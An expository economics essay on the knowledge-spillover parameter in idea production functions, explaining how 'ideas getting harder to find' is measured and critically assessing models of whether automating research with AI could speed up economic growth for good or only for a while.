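# Knowledge Spillovers over Time and Whether AI Research Can Accelerate Growth

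## How new ideas drive growth, and what "harder to find" means

Economic growth, in the sense that matters for living standards, is the rise in output per person. Economists trace much of it to better technology. They usually measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, and they think of that level as a stock of ideas, such as designs, recipes, methods and formulas. Researchers add to this stock, and it also affects what they can discover next. Researchers who start from today's physics and computers can find things that were out of reach a century ago, but they can no longer make the discoveries that others have already made. The intertemporal knowledge spillover is the net effect of existing ideas on the number of new ideas that a given research effort produces.

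Artificial intelligence has made that spillover more important to understand. If AI systems take over the work of human researchers, research effort could grow enormously. The effect on economic growth would depend heavily on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder, and by how much. Economists developed most of the tools for answering this question long ago, to explain why income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years.

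### Why ideas can sustain growth

Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that an economy which only accumulates capital, such as machines and buildings, eventually stops growing per person. This is because each addition helps less than the last. A first computer makes an office worker much more productive, but a second adds little. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the paper at the centre of his later Nobel prize, explains how growth can continue through a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it at the same time, as with a surgeon's afternoon. A design is nonrival because any number of people can use it at once.

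*Paul Romer*, Charles Jones's 2019 review of that work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, minerals, salts and a little sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Somebody had to discover the recipe once. After that, it could save any number of children every year, because using it to treat one child didn't leave less of it for others.

Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice as many hours on the design, it might have come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same two factories could make. Doubling all its inputs would then have tripled the total storage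 it produced. Economists call this increasing returns to objects and ideas taken together.

Ideas can raise living standards as the population grows because everyone can use the same idea at once, so each worker benefits from the whole stock. Machines have to be divided among workers, and a growing population needs more of them just to maintain its living standards. It is much easier to increase a total than an amount per head. A larger population has more researchers, who find more ideas for everyone to use.

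Ideas also affect later research. Romer gives the example of a patent on a widget. Its owner can stop others from making or selling widgets, but cannot stop another inventor from reading the patent and learning something that helps with the design of a "wodget". The widget's inventor earns money from widget sales but nothing for helping with the wodget. This kind of unpaid help can make the knowledge spillover positive.

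### The idea production function

Growth economists put all this into one equation, the idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Jones uses this form, with slightly different letters, in the handbook chapter *Growth and Ideas* (2005). A is the stock of ideas, and the left-hand side is the number of ideas added each year. S is research effort, most simply measured by the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the scale, and the two exponents express the economic assumptions.

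λ, the duplication parameter, describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1 they find less than twice as many, because some of them are after the same discovery; at λ = 0.5 it takes four times the researchers to double the flow. Unless otherwise noted, λ is 1 in what follows.

φ is the intertemporal knowledge spillover. It describes what happens to the same number of researchers when the stock of ideas is larger. Suppose A doubles. Each researcher then finds 2^φ times as many new ideas a year as before: twice as many at φ = 1, about 1.4 times as many at φ = 0.5, exactly as many at φ = 0, and half as many at φ = −1. Jones's name for the positive case is standing on shoulders. For the negative case Jones offers a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder, and so φ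 below 0 goes by the name of fishing out.

Both forces can operate in the same field. A better microscope helps biologists even as the obvious discoveries run out and newcomers need longer to learn what their predecessors found (the burden of knowledge). φ measures the net effect of these forces.

Growth is a matter of proportions, so the next step is to divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

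β is idea difficulty. For every 1 percent that A rises, research effort has to rise by about β percent to keep the growth rate where it was. Jones has used both φ and β in different papers, and the two notations are equivalent.

### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Romer set φ to 1, which makes β equal to 0. A then drops out of the right-hand side, and the growth rate is θ × S. A constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth indefinitely, because each researcher's output of ideas rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. On this account, an engineer today has no more human capital than an equally schooled engineer of a hundred years ago, and is more productive only because of the ideas others have discovered since.

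Romer wrote that unbounded growth in the model is "more like an assumption than a result". He chose the functional form partly because it kept the algebra simple, and he considered whether research opportunities were running out to be an empirical question. At the time, he saw nothing in recent history to suggest that they were.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that growth had not risen with the number of researchers. If growth is θ × S, five times as many researchers should produce five times the growth. By the National Science Foundation's count, the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987, so growth of 2 percent a year should have risen to about 10 percent. According to Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*, US income per person actually grew 2.5 percent a year from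 1950 to 1973 and 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995, compared with 2.0 percent over the whole period from 1870 to 2007. Population growth was not the only reason the number of researchers rose, since Jones (2002) found that their share of American workers tripled between 1950 and 1993. To account for the mismatch, the 1995 paper kept Romer's framework but allowed φ to be less than 1.

The objection is strong, but it applies specifically to models that assume φ = 1 and use total research effort as S. Some economists have kept φ at or near 1 and argued that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, so effort per product has not risen much. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report an estimate near 1 by Ang and Madsen, who found φ = 0.98 for 26 countries between 1870 and 2010.

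Jones's 2019 review also makes a logical argument against φ = 1. Under that assumption, growth does not depend on nonrivalry. A model economy could grow forever even if knowledge were rival, like a lathe, because a fixed number of researchers already makes knowledge grow exponentially. Without the assumption, nonrivalry is what keeps incomes rising, which was Romer's main insight.

### Long-run growth when φ is below 1

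With φ below 1, A stays in the denominator of the growth equation. As ideas accumulate they pull the growth rate down, and only more research effort can hold it up. Growth is steady when the top and the bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace. If the research population grows at n percent a year, S^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at g, A^β grows at βg. Setting λn equal to βg gives

g = λn / β = λn / (1 − φ)

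The economy's growth rate converges to this rate from above or below. When A grows faster than g, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth slows. The reverse happens when A grows more slowly. The formula does not include the share of people who work in research, so doubling that share would speed up growth for a while and permanently improve technology, but the growth rate would eventually return to λn/(1 − φ). Since the share cannot exceed 100 percent, n cannot stay above population growth forever. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research causes the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the models usually take as given.

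In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate φ at about −2.1 for the US economy as a whole, which makes β about 3.1. If the research population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows in the long run by 1/3.1 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year. At that rate technology takes more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

Growth has been several times faster than population growth alone would produce, because research effort has grown several times faster than the population. Almeida and colleagues cite a 2022 calculation by Jones in which population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth over the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research, and none of these gains can continue indefinitely.

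William Nordhaus derived the link between growth and population in 1969, well before Jones took it up, and called it a "peculiar result". It is less peculiar for the world as a whole. Ideas cross borders, so Taiwan's growth does not depend on the number of Taiwanese, and nobody should expect the country with the fastest-growing population to have the fastest-growing income.

### Two meanings of "as easy to find as in the past"

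Asking whether ideas are getting harder to find assumes a baseline in which they are not, and the equation allows two quite different baselines.

If a field has 1,000 ideas and 10 researchers who each add 2 ideas a year, it grows by 20 ideas, or 2 percent, in the first year. If they keep adding 20 ideas a year, the field has 2,000 ideas after 50 years. Ideas are then as easy to find as before in the sense that each researcher still finds 2 a year, and φ is 0. But 20 new ideas are now growth of only 1 percent. To grow by 2 percent again, the field needs either 20 researchers or 4 ideas a year from each of the 10. If each of the 10 does find 4, ideas are as easy to find as before in the much more demanding sense that each researcher adds the same proportional growth, and φ is 1.

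When the spillover parameter is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps research, but constant growth still requires ever more research effort. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from this range, because people can correctly say that ideas are getting easier to find, meaning that each researcher produces more of them, or harder to find, meaning that each researcher adds a smaller percentage to the stock of knowledge.

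The table compares the position after A has doubled with the position before. Its last column gives the long-run growth rate of technology if the number of researchers rises by 1 percent a year.

| φ | New ideas per researcher | Proportional growth per researcher | Researchers needed for the same growth rate | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | No steady rate; growth keeps rising |
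| 0.5 | ×1.4 | ×0.7 | ×1.4 | 2% a year |
| 0 | ×1 | ×0.5 | ×2 | 1% a year |
| −2.1 | ×0.23 | ×0.12 | ×8.6 | 0.3% a year |

The fourth column is 2^β, and this factor applies each time A doubles. After a second doubling, maintaining the same growth rate requires 4 times the original number of researchers at φ = 0 and more than 70 times at φ = −2.1. Duplication increases the number of researchers needed because the exponent becomes β/λ. At φ = 0 and λ = 0.5, one doubling of A requires 4 times the researchers.

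Without additional researchers, growth slows but doesn't stop. Suppose technology, A, is growing at 2 percent a year and the number of researchers stays fixed from then on. At φ = 1, A doubles every 35 years. At φ = 0, the first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100. At φ = −2.1, the first takes about 120 years and the second takes more than 1,000.

Bloom and colleagues use the demanding sense. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which stays constant only if φ is 1. In *Should-Read*, a comment on their paper, Equitable Growth asked why φ = 1 should be the benchmark. One historical reason is that Romer's equation assumes constant research productivity in this sense, so that is the assumption to test. This is a fair answer for growth theory, but it does not make the definition a natural reading of "harder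 to find".

A better answer, to my mind the decisive one for theory, would need no appeal to Romer: ideas have no natural unit.

Chip makers can measure progress by the number of transistors on a given area, or by how finely they can draw a line, which is proportional to the square root of that number. Switching from the first measure to the second doubles β. A field with φ = 0.4 on the first measure therefore has φ = −0.2 on the second, so the same research counts as standing on shoulders on one measure and fishing out on the other. Only φ = 1 stays the same, because β is then zero and doubling it has no effect. For the same reason, the φ of −2.1 for TFP is not directly comparable with a φ for chips or crops.

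### The case of computer chips

The two meanings of "harder to find" can differ greatly, as computer chips show. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that the doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so proportional progress per researcher had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

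Research productivity appears to rise if it is measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies transistor density by about a million, so a doubling at the end of that period adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling at the start. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is more than 50,000 times as many transistors per researcher.

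These round numbers also give a rough estimate of φ. Twenty doublings of density went with an 18-fold rise in researchers, so 2^(20β) is about 18, which makes β about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. Jones puts β for chips at about a quarter. Both estimates put φ far above 0, which means past advances in chip-making have made each researcher more prolific, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

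### Some common slips

Published accounts often confuse these cases. Almeida and colleagues treat every φ below 1 as fishing out, and add that hiring more researchers would then be like sending more fishermen to a pond without fish. But at φ = 0.5, a researcher finds about 40 percent more ideas after the stock of ideas has doubled. More researchers also raise the flow of ideas at any φ, as long as λ is above 0, although a one-off increase in their number cannot permanently raise the growth rate when φ is below 1. Almeida and colleagues also write that an economy with a constant population will keep growing at a constant rate, which is true only at φ = 1.

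*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD.AI website, wrongly defines fishing out as φ greater than one. When φ is above one, each researcher's output rises faster than the stock of ideas, so even a fixed number of researchers would produce accelerating growth, and A in the equation would become infinite in finite time. The article later cites φ = −2.1 as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, so "greater than one" is probably a mistake for "less than zero".

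Growth can continue even when φ is below 1. Jones uses the same equation to explain that growth has lasted because research effort has grown exponentially, by enough to make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The threat to growth comes from the supply of researchers. Population growth limits that supply while researchers are human, but it would not limit the supply of AI researchers.

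## Why replacing human researchers with AI may not speed up growth for long

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as it has computers for, so it is natural to expect that growth would speed up and stay fast. Some growth economists accept that research effort may rise enormously and still doubt that the faster growth would last. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI substitutes for human researchers, and so raises research effort.
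2. A given rise in research effort lifts the growth rate for good only if φ is at least 1.
3. Measured φ is well below 1.
4. So the acceleration fades.

Premise 2 follows from the growth equation, in which a larger stock of ideas slows growth whenever φ is below 1. Premise 3 rests on estimates of φ such as Bloom and colleagues' −2.1. Even if both premises are right, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because Premise 2 concerns a one-time rise in research effort. If AI makes research effort grow faster year after year, growth can stay higher at any φ. The argument therefore also assumes that AI's boost to research effort soon levels off, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

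### What "speeding up growth" can mean

People who predict that AI will speed up growth may have any of four outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What growth does | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Level effect | Ends at its old rate, with technology higher than it would have been | A one-off rise in effort, with φ below 1 |
| Temporary acceleration | Stays above its old rate for some years or decades | The same one-off rise, before its effect has worn off |
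| Permanently higher rate | Settles at a new, faster rate | A one-off rise in effort at φ = 1, or faster growth of effort with φ below 1 |
| Ever-rising rate | Keeps increasing | φ above 1, or φ = 1 with effort that keeps growing |

A temporary acceleration always comes with a level effect, because a period of faster growth leaves people richer than they would otherwise have been. Premise 2 concerns only a permanently higher growth rate, so it doesn't determine how long a temporary acceleration lasts or how much richer people are when it ends.

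In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) illustrate the ever-rising growth rate with a fixed number of researchers and φ = 2. If the first doubling of technology takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, and technology exceeds any finite level within 40 years. Such an economy would have been accelerating before AI arrived, so the interesting case for premise 2 is φ = 1, where a one-off improvement has a lasting effect on growth. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) likewise shows that when φ = 1 and the level of AI stays constant, long-run growth is faster the more effective the AI is.

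### A tenfold rise in research effort

An example shows how quickly an acceleration can fade. Suppose technology grows at a steady 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and φ is −2.1, which makes β 3.1. Keeping that growth steady requires research effort to grow by 3.1 percent a year. AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which effort grows at the same rate as before.

Growth is θ × S / A^β. At the moment of the jump S is ten times larger and A has not yet changed, so growth leaps from 1 to 10 percent. After that, A rises faster than it would have done and the denominator starts to catch up. Let x be the level of technology divided by the level it would have reached without AI, so that x starts at 1. Then

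growth rate = 10% / x^3.1

x grows at the difference between this rate and the original 1 percent. The algebra is easier with u = x^3.1, which grows 3.1 times as fast as x in proportional terms:

du/dt = 3.1 × u × (0.10/u − 0.01) = 0.031 × (10 − u)

Each year u closes about 3 percent of its remaining distance to 10. Starting from 1, it follows

u = 10 − 9e^(−0.031t)

Growth is 10 percent divided by u, so it falls to 2 percent when u reaches 5. That happens when e^(−0.031t) = 5/9, which gives t = ln(1.8)/0.031, or about 19 years. In the long run u approaches 10, so x approaches 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1. Technology ends up about 2.1 times as high as it would have been, and growth returns to 1 percent.

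Growth falls fastest at the beginning, dropping to 5 percent in under four years. But a factor of 2.1 is a large gain. Ordinary growth of 1 percent a year would take 74 years to produce it, and here the economy gets most of it within two decades. AI could therefore bring one of the largest improvements in living standards in history even if it doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

The result also depends heavily on how far φ is below 1. The next table shows the result for other values of φ, each starting from steady growth of 1 percent.

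| φ | Years until growth is back to 2% | Technology in the long run, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 19 | 2.1 times |
| 0 | 59 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 118 | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 294 | 100,000 times |
| 1 | Never | The gap keeps widening |

At φ = 0.8, the acceleration is temporary in the mathematical sense, but it lasts well beyond this century. To show that the acceleration would end within the century, the sceptical argument needs φ to be *well* below 1, as in premise 3.

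The example assumes that research effort keeps growing by 3.1 percent a year after the jump, which a human population could not sustain forever. If effort instead stays fixed, growth falls to 2 percent after 13 years and is below 1 percent after 29. The final factor is still 2.1, because growth without AI would have slowed too.

Duplication has little effect on the final gain. If λ is 0.5, the same history of growth and research effort implies a β half as large. Growth then first jumps only to about 3.2 percent, but it takes about 20 years to return to 2 percent, and the final gain is again 2.1. Duplication may also be less of a problem for AI than for human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among researchers to a fall in average ability as the profession expands, which would not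 happen with copies of an AI system.

To hold growth at 10 percent, research effort would have to keep growing ten times as fast as before, at 31 percent a year instead of 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does the same calculation with a starting rate of 4 percent and gets 40 percent a year. No human profession can grow that fast for long, but computing has grown faster. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite a finding that the computation used to build milestone AI models doubled about every six months in the deep learning era. Computation for building models is not the same as research effort, but its growth makes it hard to assume that AI would raise research effort only once.

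### When machines do some research tasks and people do the rest

The tenfold example treats AI systems as extra researchers who can do everything a human researcher does, but AI may take over only some of the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) provides the standard model of this case. The two Joneses are Charles Jones, who introduced φ below 1 in 1995, and Benjamin Jones, whose own model of research is discussed below.

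They divide research into many tasks, of which machines do a share f and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, which means that a great deal of one cannot make up for too little of another. A laboratory that can analyse a million samples an hour gains little if its staff can collect only ten. The parameter ρ measures the strength of this effect. At ρ = 1 the tasks add up, and the further ρ falls below 0, the more the result depends on the weakest task. At ρ = −1 progress follows the harmonic average of the tasks, which stays close to the smaller numbers. For example, the harmonic average of 1 and a million is about 2.

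If machines are plentiful and take over half the tasks, the same researchers can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. At ρ = −1, the automated half also no longer lowers the average, which doubles the result again. Effective research effort is then four times the number of researchers. In general, it is C × S, where S is the number of researchers and C depends on f, the share of tasks automated. At ρ = −1, C is 1/(1 − f)².

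A one-time rise in automation raises C once. If the automated share goes from 50 to 75 percent, C rises from 4 to 16 and effective research effort quadruples. At φ = 1, growth would be permanently four times as fast. With φ below 1, Aghion and colleagues conclude that automation essentially produces a level effect. At φ = −2.1, technology ends up about 1.6 times as high as it would have been.

Automation may also continue. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that each year automates a constant fraction of the tasks people still do. The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and C grows at a constant rate. Long-run growth is then

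g = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

g_S is the growth rate of the number of human researchers, as in the formula λn/(1 − φ) from the previous section. g_C is the growth rate of C, the extra effectiveness that researchers gain as they crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks. Even if the number of researchers is constant, g_C alone can sustain growth.

If φ = 0.5 and the number of researchers grows 1 percent a year, growth without automation is 2 percent a year. If the economy also automates 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and ρ = −1, then g_C is 2 percent and growth rises to (2 + 1)/0.5, or 6 percent a year. The increase is permanent, even though φ is well below 1. This is consistent with premise 2, because effective research effort keeps growing faster than before, but it undercuts the conclusion that the acceleration must fade.

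However, the formula holds only while machines remain plentiful compared with effective human effort, a condition that helps the sceptics. Aghion and colleagues note that the condition is met when φ is above 0, for example, but at φ = −2.1 it usually fails. In their model the economy builds machines out of its output, so the stock of machines grows only as fast as output does. With the same 1 percent growth in people and 1 percent rate of automation, the formula implies that technology would grow by about 1 percent a year. Output and machines would then grow by about 2 percent, while C × S grew by 3 percent. Machines would become the scarce input, and faster automation would no longer help.

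In that case, new ideas are proportional to K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines, so steady growth requires K to grow β times as fast as A. K also grows at the same rate as output, g + n. Setting βg equal to g + n gives g = n/(β − 1), or about 0.5 percent a year for n = 1 percent. Steady automation would therefore raise long-run growth from 0.3 percent to at most 0.5 percent. However, the machines in this model never get better at research, which is a poor description of computers. Trammell and Korinek allow for such improvement with a separate term, and fast enough improvement would raise that limit.

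History also gives the sceptics some support. Researchers have long been automating their work, and Aghion and colleagues list typing, ordering supplies, analysing data and sequencing genomes as examples. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that many of the great technologies of the past 150 years automated parts of research, but none of them seems to have changed long-run US growth. They may all have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. In the formula, the 2 percent already includes some g_C, and AI would raise growth only by automating research faster than microscopes, computers and the internet did. This history is a good reason not to count every automated task as a gain over the past, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might take over most research tasks within a few years, since no earlier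 technology did that.

All of this depends on ρ being below 0. Besiroglu and colleagues show that if people and machines can replace each other more easily, even a one-time rise in automation can permanently raise growth with φ below 1, because growth funds more research machines.

### How much AI could speed up a single field

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how large the first jump in progress would be. Progress can mean improvement in any outcome researchers want to improve, such as survival from a certain cancer or the efficiency of solar cells. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. What AI can do for the laboratory depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is again represented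 by ρ.

When machines become slightly more productive, progress speeds up by the percentage improvement times machines' share of research spending. Labour gets about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by about a third of a percent.

Bottlenecks limit the gains from large improvements. The middle column of the table gives Benjamin Jones's results for ρ = −1, assuming that machines initially account for a third of spending and, where the result depends on it, half of all tasks. The last column repeats the calculation from the tenfold example for each jump, using φ = −2.1.

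| What AI achieves | Initial speed of progress | Long-run level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times | 1.1 times |
| Infinite productivity at all of the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times | 1.3 times |
| All human tasks automated, at the present productivity of machines | 2.25 times | 1.3 times |
| Infinite productivity, and a quarter of human tasks automated | 4 times | 1.6 times |
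| Infinite productivity, and 90% of human tasks automated | 225 times | 5.7 times |

The second row shows how a bottleneck works. Once machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as many. The machine tasks also no longer lower the average, which gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. After that, better machines add nothing more until they take over further tasks. Benjamin Jones summarized this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in a public talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026).

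A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks human researchers now do, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today. The share of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than its skill at them. Progress in pure mathematics and software design could speed up enormously because they consist almost entirely of thinking, whereas drug development involves years of experiments on cells, animals and people.

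The case for ρ = −1 is decent but indirect. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found a value below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how the output of teams varies with the people on them, and applying their estimate to how machines combine with people is a leap. A more informal argument is that computers can do in a minute statistical work that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet nobody thinks economics has sped up to match. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* similarly points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. These comparisons show that strong bottlenecks have existed. But they come from machines that could do a few things extremely well, and the table shows how fast the limits recede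 as machines take over more tasks.

The economy as a whole has a second layer of bottlenecks. Speeding up software design tenfold does little for overall growth if construction, health care and restaurants don't improve, because people then spend a larger share of their income on those. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck.

The figures in the middle column are for the moment of the jump. Benjamin Jones notes that long-run gains are smaller when φ is below 1, but does not apply this to the more hopeful part of his paper. In his example there, growth rises from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, a factor of 1.44, which would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years if the faster growth lasted the whole time. If the factor of 1.44 came from a one-off improvement and φ were −2.1, they would be about 16 times richer, compared with 14 or 15 times without AI. Reaching 50 times would require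 AI to keep taking over new tasks.

### The three models of Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira

Almeida and colleagues object that most models treat AI as a tool and leave out how AI improves. They add an equation for the stock of AI knowledge and try three ways of connecting it to other research. They conclude that a growth explosion is "not imminent", but their models support this conclusion less well than they appear to.

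In their first model, AI helps researchers discard dead ends, which raises λ, the exponent on research effort. λ grows with the logarithm of AI knowledge, multiplied by a constant ψ for the strength of AI. If the number of researchers grows, so does the growth rate, without limit. If the number is constant, their equation 14 reduces to

proportional change in g_L = ψR₀ × g_AI − β × g_L

Here g_L is the growth rate of general knowledge, g_AI is the growth rate of AI knowledge, R₀ is the logarithm of the number of researchers, and β is idea difficulty. Equation 15 should repeat this, but the two growth rates have changed places, and it reads ψR₀ × g_L − β × g_AI. The paper then derives a steady growth rate of β × g_AI/(ψR₀). The correct answer is

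g_L = ψR₀ × g_AI / β

If ψR₀ is 1, β is 3.1 and AI knowledge grows by 5 percent a year, the correct rate is 1.6 percent, but the printed formula gives 15.5 percent. The printed formula also implies that growth is faster when ideas are harder to find and slower when AI is stronger, which cannot be what was intended. And it makes the steady rate unstable, whereas in the correct version growth returns to that rate after a disturbance. In the corrected model, AI sustains growth indefinitely with a constant number of researchers and φ far below 1. This result depends on the generous assumption that λ rises without limit, but it hardly supports a sceptical conclusion.

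The second model has two kinds of research, general and AI, and progress in each makes researchers in the other more effective. In their main scenario, Almeida and colleagues set β at 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for AI, using semiconductors as the source for the AI figure. They also assume λ = 0.8 and 1 percent more researchers each year. In the long run, general knowledge then grows by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. Without help from AI, general knowledge would grow by only 0.8 × 1/3.1, or 0.26 percent, a year, so AI makes its long-run growth about six times as fast.

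They find explosive growth when they make β negative for AI, which means a φ above 1, and they regard such cases as unlikely. But the model's own stability condition is less demanding. Growth settles down only if the product of the two β values is greater than the product of the two λ values, which is 0.64. With 3.1 and 0.4 the product is 1.24. The estimates for computer chips in the previous section were lower than 0.4, and they make a great difference:

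| β for AI research | Long-run growth of general knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6% a year |
| 0.25 | 6.2% a year |
| 0.2 | No steady rate; growth explodes |

When β for AI research is 0.2, φ is −2.1 for general research and 0.8 for AI research, so growth explodes even though both values of φ are below 1. Nobody knows β for AI research precisely enough to say which of these rows is correct, so we can't conclude from the model that an explosion is unlikely.

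The simulations with a shrinking population have a different problem, which is that their results contradict the model's equations. Almeida and colleagues report that when the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, general knowledge shrinks by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. But in their equations the growth rate is always a product of positive numbers, so knowledge can never shrink. Its growth would instead slow towards zero.

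When they use the US Census Bureau's population projections, the long-run growth rate of general knowledge falls from 0.8 percent to slightly below zero over the century. In their simulation of the path towards the long-run rates, AI knowledge surges for about ten years and then grows more slowly, which is the basis for their claim that any explosion would be brief. Yet at the end of the century general knowledge is still growing by 2.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 9 percent, far above the long-run rates, so the acceleration can take longer than a lifetime to fade. With a second set of estimates from other studies, the surge is smaller and lasts longer.

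In the third model, AI helps researchers find and combine what others already know, so φ rises with the ratio of AI knowledge to general knowledge. A field could begin with fishing out, move to positive spillovers, and eventually reach φ = 1. The idea is appealing because it treats φ as something AI might change. But the simulation is hard to believe, because its long-run growth starts near 15 percent a year and falls to about −3 percent, while the paper's formula keeps growth below the rate of population growth, which starts at 0.5 percent.

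Almeida and colleagues built all three models around human researchers. They acknowledged that if machines could do all human work, an economy could accumulate labour as it does capital, and almost all standard models would then predict explosive growth. But in January 2024 they left such machines out because they considered them to be in "the realms of science fiction", and they quoted Charles Jones, who had called the prospect "quite far-fetched" in 2022.

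Economists have since brought that prospect into their main models. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues model AI automating a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. The most modest of their three scenarios adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and the others assume substantial and extreme change. In the revised abstract of their review, published in a journal in 2026, Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that systems able to "automate essentially all work" are close. They read the literature as showing that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would add to the acceleration but might not produce it alone. Once machines can do the research, an economy can keep increasing its research effort by building more of them.

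## Why a weaker condition suffices when growth pays for more machine research

When machines do research, a discovery that raises output also leads to more research, because the economy can invest some of the extra output in more machines. If output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same share of it, the stock of machines eventually doubles too. Higher output does little to increase the number of human researchers, because the birth rate in rich countries depends little on the size of the economy.

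The sceptical argument needed φ to be below 1 because it was about a one-time increase in research effort from AI. If research effort grows with its own results, growth can keep speeding up even when φ is much lower than 1. Each discovery still makes the next one harder, but it also adds researchers, and growth speeds up if the second effect is larger.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* measures progress in steps, each of which multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate whether people or robots do the research, so each step takes twice as much research as the one before. If people do the inventing and their number doubles every century, every step takes a century. Suppose instead that robots do it, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots. The next step needs twice the work but has ten times the workers,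 so it takes 20 years. The following step takes 4 years, and the one after that less than a year. If each step allowed only four times as many robots, each would still take half as long as the one before. Progress slows down only if each step less than doubles the number of robots.

### The examples of Aghion, Jones and Jones

Aghion and colleagues work through four examples of explosive growth. In some, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on every date. In others, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which is impossible in a real economy, so the equations must stop describing the economy accurately before then.

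In the first example, machines make all the goods, and output is A × K, where K is again the stock of machines. Suppose machines produce half their value in a year, the economy invests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, it doubles in 70 years. Machines then produce their full value every year, and their number grows by 15 percent a year. After another 70 years, their number grows by 35 percent a year. Technology never accelerates in this example, so φ matters only for whether ideas keep coming at a steady rate.

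In the second example, machines do all the research while people make the goods. New ideas per year are K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines. Output is A times the number of workers, so with a constant workforce K roughly keeps pace with A. Replacing K with A gives A × A^φ new ideas a year, which is a growth rate of A^φ. If φ is above 0, growth keeps rising and A becomes infinite in a finite time. With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. If automation first lifts growth to 10 percent, it takes only 20 years from then. At φ = 0 growth is steady, and below 0 it slows down unless the workforce grows.

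In the third example, people keep some of the tasks in both research and making goods. The example assumes that ρ is 0, between the strong bottlenecks at −1 and the simple adding up at 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If machines do a share f of the tasks, 1 percent more machines raises the amount of research or goods produced by f percent, no matter how plentiful machines already are. Growth can then explode without full automation. If machines do half the tasks in both research and making goods, φ = 0.5 is more than enough when output is proportional to A.

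The last step of the printed proof for this example was wrong, but the result holds. Philip Trammell pointed out the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones has marked the error in the copy on his website, where he also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that he calls elegant.

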